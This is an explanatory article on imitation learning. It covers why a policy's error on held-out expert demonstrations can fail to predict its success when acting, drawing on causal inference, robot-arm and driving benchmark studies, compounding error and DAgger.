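# Testing imitators by watching and by letting them act: why a policy that matches expert data can fail when deployed

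## What is the difference between watching an imitator predict and letting it act?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert who can already do it. The expert is usually a person but sometimes another program, and each recorded episode of what the expert observed and did is called a demonstration. Training produces a policy, a rule that uses what has happened so far to choose the next action or give a probability for each possible action. A policy trained to act as the expert did is called an imitator. Engineers have built imitators to drive cars and work robot arms. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the simplest form of imitation learning back to Widrow and Smith in 1964.

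That simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the imitator to predict the expert's next action from each recorded moment. An optimiser adjusts the imitator until its predictions are close to what the expert did. We can then test it by watching it predict on new recordings or by letting it act. The two tests sometimes give very different results, and causal inference, the theory of how to reason from data about the effects of actions, explains much of the difference.

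### A ball and a basket

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) studied four kinds of imitator on a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball placed alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket. A person first did the task 225 times by remote control, while two cameras and the arm's joint sensors recorded at 30 frames a second. Cowling set 25 of these demonstrations aside and trained the imitators on between 12 and 200 of the others.

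The first test uses the 25 spare demonstrations. At each frame, the imitator receives the recorded images and joint positions and predicts the next movements, and Cowling measures how far the prediction is from what the person did. The average over all frames is the held-out error. The driving literature calls this procedure open-loop testing. The predictions don't affect later frames. If the imitator predicts at frame 200 that the gripper should open, frame 201 will still show it closed, because the person kept it closed.

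The second test is a rollout, also known as closed-loop testing. The arm starts from its rest pose with a ball on the board, and the imitator chooses every movement for up to 30 seconds. If it opens the gripper at frame 200, it has to choose its next movement at frame 201 with the ball falling.

In 930 rollouts, Cowling found that the imitator with the lowest held-out error got the ball into the basket only 3 times in 110. Its error was lower partly because Cowling scored it over a shorter stretch of future movement than some of the other imitators, and short-range predictions are easier. It did fail at the task, though, and in 96% of its rollouts the arm never left the rest pose. The demonstrations it learned from began with a moment of stillness. Predicting "stay still" at that point adds little error on a recording, because the person moves the arm a second later whatever the imitator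 predicts. When the imitator controlled the arm, the same prediction left it at rest, because no person was there to move it.

### Two averages

Some notation makes the contrast exact. Write h for a history, meaning everything observed and done so far in an episode, a for the expert's next action, π for the imitator's policy, and Y for the outcome somebody cares about, say 1 if the ball lands in the basket and 0 if it does not. The two tests then estimate these two quantities:

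- Held-out error: E[ loss(π(h), a) ], where the expert produced both h and a.
- Expected outcome: E[ Y | do(π) ], where the imitator's own earlier actions helped to produce every h.

E stands for an average over episodes, and do(π) means, for now, "with the imitator in control". The first quantity measures disagreement with the expert, and the second measures success. They also differ in whose histories they average over, which is easier to overlook. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) gives the usual training objective as the squared gap between the expert's action and the policy's, averaged over situations that the expert generated. Only a subscript under the averaging sign shows that these situations come from the expert. A history that the expert never produces has zero weight in the held-out error, however often the imitator produces it.

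### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Defining do(π) precisely requires a causal model. The usual kind is the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which lists variables and the mechanism that sets each one. Background variables get their values by chance, from outside the model. Every other variable is a function of background variables and of its parents, which are its direct causes within the model. A causal graph draws each variable as a node, with an arrow from each parent to its child.

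Two variables can vary together without an arrow between them when a third variable causes both. This common cause is called a confounder.

Seeing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine. The pressure in the boiler determines the reading on the gauge, so a low reading is good evidence of low pressure. But if someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change. P(pressure | reading = 0) is the distribution of pressure when the gauge happens to show zero, whereas P(pressure | do(reading = 0)) is the distribution when someone makes it show zero. The do-operator replaces the mechanism that normally sets a variable with a constant and leaves every other mechanism alone. On the graph, this means erasing the arrows that point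 into the variable and keeping those that point out of it.

Watching and acting can even lead to opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive against 32% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to help. But only 25% would survive if everyone got the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. Resistance is the confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who survives.

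An imitator does not hold its action at a constant, so it needs a slightly wider operation. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, define do(π) as the removal of the mechanism by which the expert chose an action, with the policy π put in its place. Over a whole episode the swap happens at every step. Let o stand for an observation and u for hidden context, facts about the episode that the expert may know and the imitator cannot see. The probability of a particular episode is then

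- with the expert acting: P(u, o₁) × ∏ₜ expert(aₜ | hₜ, u) × world(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, u)
- with the imitator acting: P(u, o₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) × world(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, u)

Both lines have the same starting conditions, and the world responds to actions in the same way. Only the rule for choosing actions differs. That rule applies at every step, and each action becomes part of the next history, so a small change in the rule can alter every history that follows. Averaging Y over episodes from the second line gives E[ Y | do(π) ].

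The lines coincide if π matches the expert's rule exactly on every history the expert can reach, whatever the value of u. Since π has no access to u, this requires an expert whose choices do not depend on u once h is known. Real imitators also match only approximately, so when they act, they have some probability of reaching histories on which they were never tested against a demonstration.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

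Pearl sorts questions about a causal model into three levels, and each level has its version for the ball-picking arm.

The first level is seeing, which includes questions such as how likely the expert is to close the gripper when the camera shows the ball between the fingers. The answer depends on the observational distribution, which is how the variables vary together when nobody interferes, and we can estimate it from enough demonstrations. Held-out error is also at this level because it is measured on data from the same distribution.

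At the level of doing, one asks how often the ball will reach the basket if the imitator runs the arm. This concerns the interventional distribution, P(Y | do(π)), and each rollout is a draw from it. (A takeover test, which follows a demonstration up to a chosen moment and only then gives the imitator control, is an intervention as well.)

Imagining concerns a particular episode that has already happened. Suppose the gripper closed too soon and knocked the ball away. Would the ball have reached the basket if the gripper had closed half a second later? The question changes the timing but keeps everything else about that episode the same, including chance details of lighting and friction. Another rollout can't answer it, because those details would vary. Bareinboim and colleagues ask the same sort of question about the untreated patients who died in their example, and calculate that the drug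 would have saved about 2% of them. They could calculate this only because they had written the model themselves. An experiment can't treat those patients again, but a simulator can replay an episode with the same random numbers and a different action.

### Two models, one set of recordings

A small example shows that answers at the first level need not determine answers at the second. The arm has two trays in front of it, one on the left and one on the right. A is the tray the arm goes to, and Y is the tray that holds the ball at the end, with 1 for left and 0 for right.

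In model 1, the arm is carrying the ball. The expert tosses a fair coin to pick a tray, and the arm goes there and drops the ball, so Y takes the value of A. The graph is A → Y.

In model 2 the arm carries nothing. Before the recording starts, somebody tosses a fair coin to choose a tray and puts the ball in it. The expert knows the result and points the arm at that tray. The graph is A ← coin → Y, and the recordings don't show the coin.

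| | Model 1: A sets Y | Model 2: a hidden coin sets both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recordings with A = 1 and Y = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of recordings with A = 0 and Y = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that Y = 1 on seeing A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that Y = 1 under do(A = 1) | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row follows from the definition of the do-operator. In model 1, setting A to 1 replaces the expert's coin with the constant 1, and Y still copies A, so Y is 1. In model 2, setting A to 1 removes the arrow from the hidden coin to A. The ball stays where the coin put it, which is the left tray half the time.

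An imitator trained on these recordings has nothing before A from which to predict A, so the best it can do is go left with probability 1/2. Its held-out error is the same in both models. A rollout succeeds if the arm and the ball end up at the same tray, as they always do for the expert. The imitator succeeds every time in model 1 and half the time in model 2, and even a million more recordings of A and Y would not help determine which model is correct.

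With more variables, many more wrong causal models can fit the same recordings. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers n variables that are all copies of a single fair coin flip, so a recording shows either all zeros or all ones. The copying could follow any tree of arrows that starts from one variable, and there are n to the power n − 1 such trees. Ten variables therefore give a billion models with identical recordings, and any two of them predict different effects for at least one intervention. Emadi built these models to make the gap large, so the count is not an estimate for robot data.

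### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that examples like the two trays are the normal case. In their theorem, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every structural causal model over the same observed variables that agrees with the true model on all the lower-level facts also agrees with it on all the higher-level facts. If doing collapsed to seeing, we could work out the effect of any action from the correlations.

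According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the three levels almost never collapse. "Almost never" here means that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero over a suitable encoding of the models, where models that agree on every question at all three levels count as one. Lebesgue measure is length, area or volume extended to any number of dimensions. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of containing a collapse, much as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board. Such models do exist. In fully deterministic ones, for instance, the answers about doing settle the answers about imagining, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out.

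The step from seeing to doing is the one that matters for imitators, and for that step the result holds without the "almost". Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, whatever the true model is, another model has the same observational distribution but different interventional facts. If the variables depend on one another at all, their proof builds the other model by making every observed variable depend only on a single hidden cause. The same construction turns model 1 into model 2.

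It is easy to take too much from this. The theorem does not imply that recordings are silent about every action. It implies that some questions about actions will go unanswered if one is willing to entertain every model that fits the recordings, and people seldom are. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal inference in general needs assumptions from somewhere other than the data, and much of their chapter is about which assumptions are enough. If one knows the causal graph and there are no hidden confounders, every interventional distribution follows from the observational one:

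P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), taken over the variables that nobody has set.

If we assume that the graph of the two trays is A → Y with no hidden coin, we can calculate from the recordings that do(A = 1) is certain to put the ball on the left. This conclusion depends on the assumption, because the recordings fit the other graph equally well. When the graph includes a hidden confounder, even knowing all its arrows may not be enough to determine an intervention's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution in which the same intervention succeeds with probability 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other.

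Zhang and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning matches the expert's results if the imitator reproduces the expert's rule and sees everything that fed into the expert's choice, and if no hidden confounder acts on that choice. In model 2, the imitator could not see the coin that fed into the expert's choice, so this guarantee does not apply. The recordings look the same whether or not the imitator sees everything the expert used, so anyone relying on the guarantee needs another source to find out what the expert knew.

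## How well does held-out error predict success in practice?

How often held-out error misleads has to be measured experimentally, by recording the held-out error and rollout success of many imitators and checking whether those with lower error succeed more often. Researchers often summarise the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is +1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If held-out error predicted the ranking perfectly, its correlation with success would be −1, because lower error would always go with higher success.

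### Four families of imitator on one arm

Cowling made this comparison for 82 checkpoints (saved copies of imitators) from four families, all on the arm that drops a green ball in a basket. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. ACT outputs a long stretch of movement in one go, while Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a movement. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, learned from large collections of other robots' recordings before Cowling trained them further on the ball task.

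Each family learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, in most cases with several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data, so two seeds can produce different imitators from identical demonstrations. Diffusion Policy has two rows in the table because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations with the motionless start removed.

| Imitator | Checkpoints | Correlation of held-out error with success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
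|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Within every family, lower error went with more success, strongly for ACT and only weakly for the untrimmed Diffusion Policy. But extra demonstrations both lower the error and raise the success rate. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Cowling therefore simulated the correlation that would appear if success depended only on the number of demonstrations, and the simulated values were close to the real ones. Measuring an imitator's error would have added almost nothing to a prediction of success based on its number of demonstrations.

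The last column compares only checkpoints that learned from the same demonstrations, which removes this common cause, and the correlation disappears. I would not take this as proof that error and success are unrelated, because seeds differed in error by only about 1% for SmolVLA and 4 to 7% for ACT, while a success rate from ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) also reports that testing the same checkpoint twice gave results that differed by 2 successes in 10 on average. That much noise could obscure a modest relation. Still, held-out error would not have helped anyone pick the best seed.

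Between families, lower error tended to go with less success. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, counting all amounts of data.

The +0.90 correlation warrants caution because it is based on only five items. Of the 120 ways to order them, 5 would give a correlation at least that high. Cowling's scoring also put ACT at a disadvantage by covering 3.3 seconds of future movement for ACT and only 0.8 seconds for Diffusion Policy.

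### The failure to start

Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly on error, because Cowling scored both on the same 50 frames. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5), but π0.5 succeeded in 73% of its rollouts and SmolVLA in 38%.

Nearly all of the difference in success rate between SmolVLA and π0.5 comes from whether the arm moved. Under SmolVLA, the arm moved in 21 of 40 rollouts (2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten for the four seeds). About 15 of those 21 succeeded, which is 71% of the rollouts where the arm moved but 38% of all 40. Under π0.5, the arm always moved, and 73% of rollouts succeeded.

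The most common failure in the study was that the robot never started moving. This happened in 96% of rollouts for the untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% for SmolVLA and 9% for the trimmed Diffusion Policy, but in none for ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the person moved in every demonstration.

An imitator that has the problem even has an advantage when tested on the recordings. Demonstrations typically start with 2.8 seconds of stillness, and these idle stretches make up 17% of all frames. An imitator that predicts "stay still" whenever the arm is at rest will be right on almost all of them. Cowling compares it to cloned drivers that stop and then fail to set off again, a problem researchers have linked to causal confusion.

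Trimming the stillness from the demonstrations tests this explanation by removing the suspected cause. Four Diffusion Policy models trained on the untrimmed demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 40 rollouts (5%). Their counterparts, trained with the same seeds on the trimmed demonstrations, succeeded in 34 of 70 (49%). Held-out error did not predict this improvement. It was slightly worse for the trimmed models, although Cowling had to score them on a different set of frames, so the two errors are not strictly comparable.

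Lighting also affected the results. Cowling ran the rollouts in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50. In brighter light, the same checkpoints started in 16 of 50. The held-out demonstrations came from the same recording sessions as the training data, so error on them could not reveal a weakness to dim light either.

Held-out error seems to predict success much better once we exclude rollouts in which the arm never started. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success among the remaining rollouts was −0.81, while its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. The −0.81 still mixes checkpoints trained on different numbers of demonstrations, so some of it may again reflect the amount of data. Error averaged over all frames doesn't show whether the arm will start, but it might be possible to check this without running the robot.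 Cowling suggests showing each imitator the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predictions would move the arm within a second.

All of these results come from a detailed case study by one author, using one arm and one task, so the +0.90 in particular may not hold generally. Cowling also gave each family a single training recipe, so the results compare typical ways of using these imitators and provide little evidence of the best each could do.

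### What other robot studies found

Warnings about held-out error predate these imitators. In 2021, the robomimic study tested six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks. According to Cowling, its results showed that choosing a checkpoint by validation loss could mean ending up with one that was 50 to 100% worse than the best available. More recent studies agree that held-out error is an unreliable predictor of success, but they disagree about where it fails.

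Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared 27 checkpoints on simulated manipulation tasks. Overall, the rank correlation between ordinary held-out error and success was −0.61. It was −1 when the checkpoints differed only in how long they had trained, but +0.90 when they differed only in the amount of training data, so in that comparison the more successful imitators tended to have higher error. Cowling saw the opposite within each family, where more data lowered error and raised success.

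Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch between error and success to the frames that matter least to the task. A gripper carrying a bottle can lift it high or keep it low, so an imitator that chooses a different height from the expert can have a large error without endangering the task. The grasp takes up far fewer frames but requires much more precision. They therefore had a vision-language model mark the critical stretches of each demonstration, such as grasping or inserting, and measured error only there, allowing for small differences in timing. The overall correlation improved to −0.87, and the correlation for checkpoints that differed in training data changed from positive to −0.70. The subgroups contain only three to six checkpoints each, so I would put more weight on the overall improvement than on the result for any one subgroup.

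A larger search on a real robot was less encouraging. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, trained 281 policies for a five-fingered hand to pull a network cable out of one socket and plug it into another. They ran about 1,700 trials and computed 67 measures on held-out demonstrations. Only five measures tracked success reliably, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. They did so only for plugging in the cable, among 21 checkpoints from a single family.

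Those five measures mostly describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted movement is, rather than how close it is to the expert's. They overlap so much that they are effectively one measure. None of the 67 measures correlated with how often the hand picked up the connector. Abbas and colleagues think this is because grasps go wrong at first contact, and a replayed recording does not show what would have happened when the imitator itself made contact.

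The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a comparison between action error and a simulator called SIMPLER as predictors of real success. Across six policy checkpoints for a Google robot, low action error had an average Pearson correlation of only 0.31 with real success, while success in simulated scenes made to look like the real ones had a correlation of 0.92. The simulator may have predicted success better because it lets the imitator act, though six checkpoints is a small sample.

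Held-out "error" can mean either the training loss or the error of the finished movement, and the two can change differently during training. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to demonstrations, and their training loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, but the arm receives only the finished movement. When Cowling followed these imitators through training, their loss on held-out demonstrations rose to between two and five times its starting value, while the error of the finished movement stayed about level or fell by as much as 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through training.

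### Distance from the expert's path in driving

An imitator that drives a car often outputs a planned path for the next few seconds. Its held-out error is traditionally the average distance between this path and the one the expert drove.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues found that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. They also found that the error predicted driving performance better with a better choice of held-out data and error measure.

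Path distance is no more reliable a predictor for newer systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving systems and found no clear relation between path distance and driving performance in simulation. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures it lists give −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is good evidence of a relation.

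A driving system can have higher held-out error than another and still complete more routes. Plans from iPad (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) were on average farther from the expert's path than those from an older system, UniAD (0.97 against 0.73). But iPad completed 36% of simulated routes in time and without a traffic violation, compared with 16% for UniAD.

### Scoring what the plan would lead to

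NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, does not score distance from the expert's path. Its software simulates the car following the imitator's plan for four seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The first two parts multiply everything else, so causing a crash with another road user or leaving the drivable area makes the whole score zero. The time-to-collision part is zero if the car would hit something within a second by keeping its current speed and heading. Progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to an estimate of how far a car could safely have gone.

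Bench2Drive, by contrast, is a closed-loop test. The imitator drives 220 short routes in a simulator where other traffic reacts to it, and its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. (Closed-loop benchmarks have flaws of their own, so this is not a perfect measure of driving either.)

Wang and colleagues found eight systems with complete results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the systems' NAVSIM scores and Bench2Drive driving scores was 0.90. Higher is better on both, so perfect agreement would be +1. Of the 28 possible pairs of systems, 25 were in the same order on both benchmarks.

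Two of the three reversed pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, where Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 overtook it.

| | Hydra-NeXt | VADv2 | SafeDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 98.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| On the road | 97.7 | 97.4 | 99.0 |
| Time to collision | 94.6 | 95.7 | 97.2 |
| Progress | 81.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| NAVSIM score | 88.6 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 73.9 | 76.2 | 66.8 |

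Two systems overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive, by 7 and 9 points, although SafeDrive is ahead of both on every part of the NAVSIM score that separates the three. No change in the weights of those parts could put it behind the other two. Chance is not an obvious explanation for the Bench2Drive gaps, because the same system can vary by only about 5 points from run to run. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive is too cautious and loses points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly. This is hard to accept, because in their own results SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the other systems, and they also say that the scoring rules used for this comparison count slow driving separately, outside the driving score.

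Wang and colleagues also correlated each part of the score with closed-loop driving. The correlation was 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which is too narrow a range to separate good systems from bad ones, so the low correlation does not show that collisions are unimportant.

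Results differ again within a single system. Guo and colleagues compared 20 checkpoints from the later part of iPad's training, using a similar set of scores on recorded traffic. The overall score and progress correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance. Collision avoidance, time to collision and comfort correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer on the recordings tended to drive worse. They suspect this is because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car. They also point out that Bench2Drive has many hazards that call for hard braking, which lowers the comfort score but may prevent a crash. Late checkpoints of one system probably differ much less than eight separate systems do, which could also make these correlations less stable.

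### Why consequences say more than distance

Suppose the expert drives past a row of parked cars with half a metre to spare. A plan that runs half a metre farther out, into an empty lane, is harmless, but one that runs half a metre farther in hits a car. Both plans are the same distance from the expert's path, so only a collision check distinguishes them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give a similar example of two equally distant paths, one smooth and the other with needless hard braking.

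Distance can also penalise good driving. If the expert passed an obstacle on the left, a safe plan to pass it on the right gets a large error. And a plan to wait forever behind a parked van may stay close to the expert's path for a second or two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists route progress, collision avoidance and obedience to traffic rules among the things that distance often fails to measure.

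In the earlier notation, path distance measures disagreement with the expert's action a, whereas the NAVSIM score roughly estimates the outcome Y. The recordings alone cannot provide that estimate, so NAVSIM adds a model of how the car moves and the assumption that nobody else reacts to it. Going from seeing to doing requires outside causal assumptions of this sort, but the assumption that nobody else reacts is wrong in some of the cases that matter most. If the imitator cuts in front of another car, the other car carries on as recorded, when a real driver might brake or swerve.

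The NAVSIM score also cannot measure how well the imitator recovers from its own mistakes, because every plan starts from a situation the recorded driver reached.

Some evidence suggests that scoring the consequences of a policy's actions predicts driving success better than measuring distance from the expert's path, but it is not conclusive. The NAVSIM score correlated at 0.90 with the driving score, and path distance at close to zero. However, these figures come from two comparisons that have only three systems in common and used different rules for the driving score. A fair test would compute both measures for the same systems under the same rules.

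### How far the correlations can be trusted

How well held-out error correlates with success depends on which imitators are compared. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the correlation was perfect when the imitators differed in training length, but it had the wrong sign when they differed in amount of data, with lower error going with less success. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law as they scaled up one family of driving models, but the relation did not hold across families. So even if held-out error predicts success well within one family, there is little reason to trust it for choosing between two.

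Even within one family, a measure that correlates well with success overall can fail to identify the best checkpoint. *RACE* (2026), a study of how to choose robot checkpoints without rollouts, points out that a measure can track the early improvement during training and still miss a later decline or the point where success peaks. Such errors matter most among the later checkpoints, because people usually choose from those.

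A rank correlation also doesn't give a success rate, so even an entirely correct ranking can put an unusable imitator first. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a cloned driver with low validation loss that succeeded in only 17.3% of 1,000 simulated scenarios, even though it was the best of three cloned drivers.

Researchers disagree about how useful offline measures still are in practice. Abbas and colleagues think these measures can shortlist imitators for testing on the robot. Cowling would use held-out error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, but not to choose which imitators to test on the robot, since the one with the lowest error turned out to be the worst. I think Cowling's caution is right for comparisons between families of imitators. A shortlist is easier to defend within one family, if someone has already checked the measure against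 rollouts for the same task. Abbas and colleagues could recommend their smoothness measure for plugging in a cable only because they had already had the robot hand attempt that task hundreds of times.

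## How do small errors grow when the imitator's own actions decide what it sees next?

An imitator that responds to the right features of every recorded situation, but slightly inaccurately, can still do far worse in a rollout than its held-out error suggests. Suppose a cloned driver drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The expert never drove there, so no demonstration shows how to steer back, and the next action is more likely to be wrong. A wrong action then takes the car even farther from anything in the recordings.

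Researchers call this compounding error. It is a case of covariate shift, in which a model meets different inputs in use than in training, but the right response to each input stays the same. Compounding error can occur without causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on something that correlates with the expert's action rather than causes it.

### A 1% error over 100 steps

If an imitator chooses the wrong action at 1% of the steps in held-out demonstrations, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. The severity of failure in the other 63% of runs depends on what happens after a mistake.

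If a slip doesn't affect later steps, the chance of error at each step stays at 1%, and the expected number of wrong steps over 100 steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the imitator never recovers from its first slip, every later step is wrong too. The chance that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing over 100 steps gives an expected total of about 37 wrong steps.

Most tasks lie somewhere in between. The table assumes that once an imitator goes off course, it acts wrongly until it recovers, and that its chance of recovering is the same at each step.

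| Chance of getting back at each step | Expected wrong steps in 100 | Expected wrong steps in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each slip stands alone | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| None | 37.2 | 114.3 |

Held-out error is 1% in every row because the expert's recordings contain no off-course steps, so we can't use it to determine which row applies to a policy. With some chance of recovery, doubling the length of the task roughly doubles the number of wrong steps. With no chance of recovery, it triples the number at an error rate of 1% per step and nearly quadruples it at 0.1%, from 4.9 to 18.8.

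### Where the quadratic bound comes from

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the harm from compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, often called the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the imitator's expected total cost and J(expert) for the expert's. If the imitator disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps the expert recorded, then

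J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound T²ε is the chance of a slip multiplied by the most damage a slip can do. Until its first slip, the imitator is in situations that the expert also reaches, so the error rate ε measured on the recordings still applies, and the chance of a slip somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After a slip, the recordings put no limit on what goes wrong, so the proof uses the worst case, a penalty of 1 at every step, which totals T.

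For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100 extra wrong steps, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing at most one extra wrong step would require an error rate of 0.01%.

The bound is pessimistic, but no better one holds for every task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. At an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs. For small error rates, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T²ε.

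### DAgger: asking the expert about the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It is a form of on-policy training, in which the imitator learns from situations its own actions produced.

1. The expert performs the task, and an imitator trains on the recordings.
2. The imitator performs the task. (In some versions the expert still takes a share of the actions in early rounds.)
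3. For every situation the imitator reached, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. These new examples join all the earlier ones, and a new imitator trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the imitator that does best in validation is the final one.

The expert's answers in step 3 show how to get back on course, which ordinary demonstrations rarely do. After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, at least one of the imitators satisfies

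J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the lowest error that any single policy of the chosen type could have had across all the situations collected. The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Replacing the expert with the imitator one step at a time shows why T appears only once. At first, the expert takes every action in the episode. The imitator then takes the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes them all, with the expert finishing the episode each time. Each change affects who acts at a single step, and it adds cost, at most u, only if the imitator and the expert disagree there. Because the imitator's own actions led to that step, the relevant error rate is the one on situations the imitator reaches itself. Over all T changes, the added cost is at most uT times that error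 rate.

DAgger controls this error rate by scoring each round's policy on the situations that policy produced. It uses a "no-regret" learning method, whose average error over many rounds approaches ε_N, the error of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. If the average is close to ε_N, at least one policy in the sequence must have an error about that low on the situations it produced.

The bound depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake, which u measures. If the expert can undo any mistake within about five steps, u is around 5, and an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most about 5 to the cost, apart from the constant. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. For example, DAgger can teach an imitator to steer a car away from a cliff edge, but the expert's answers can't help once the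 car has gone over. The bound is also weak if ε_N is large, as it will be when the imitator is too simple to learn both the normal task and the recoveries.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. The expert was a human player, and the imitator steered using a linear function of the pixels in a small image. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from expert to imitator, still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds, while with DAgger the kart had stopped falling after 15.

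In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against one, a position the expert never reached, so it had no example of how to get free. Extra examples from DAgger's later rounds taught it to escape. Cowling's robot arm got stuck in a similar way, never leaving its rest pose, but the cause was different because every demonstration began in that pose.

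DAgger is demanding for a human expert, who has to say how they would steer while the imitator drives the car. Much of the later theory is about when this extra work is necessary.

### When more demonstrations are enough

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the imitator could in principle copy the expert exactly and whether the expert ever visits the situations the imitator will get into.

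In the easy regime, an exact copy is possible, so with unlimited data ε falls to zero, and so does T²ε. In the hard regime, an exact copy is impossible and the imitator reaches places the expert never goes. Some error always remains, and only further access to the expert can prevent quadratic growth in the worst case. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that hidden context can put a problem outside the easy regime, because an imitator cannot exactly copy choices that depend on facts it cannot see.

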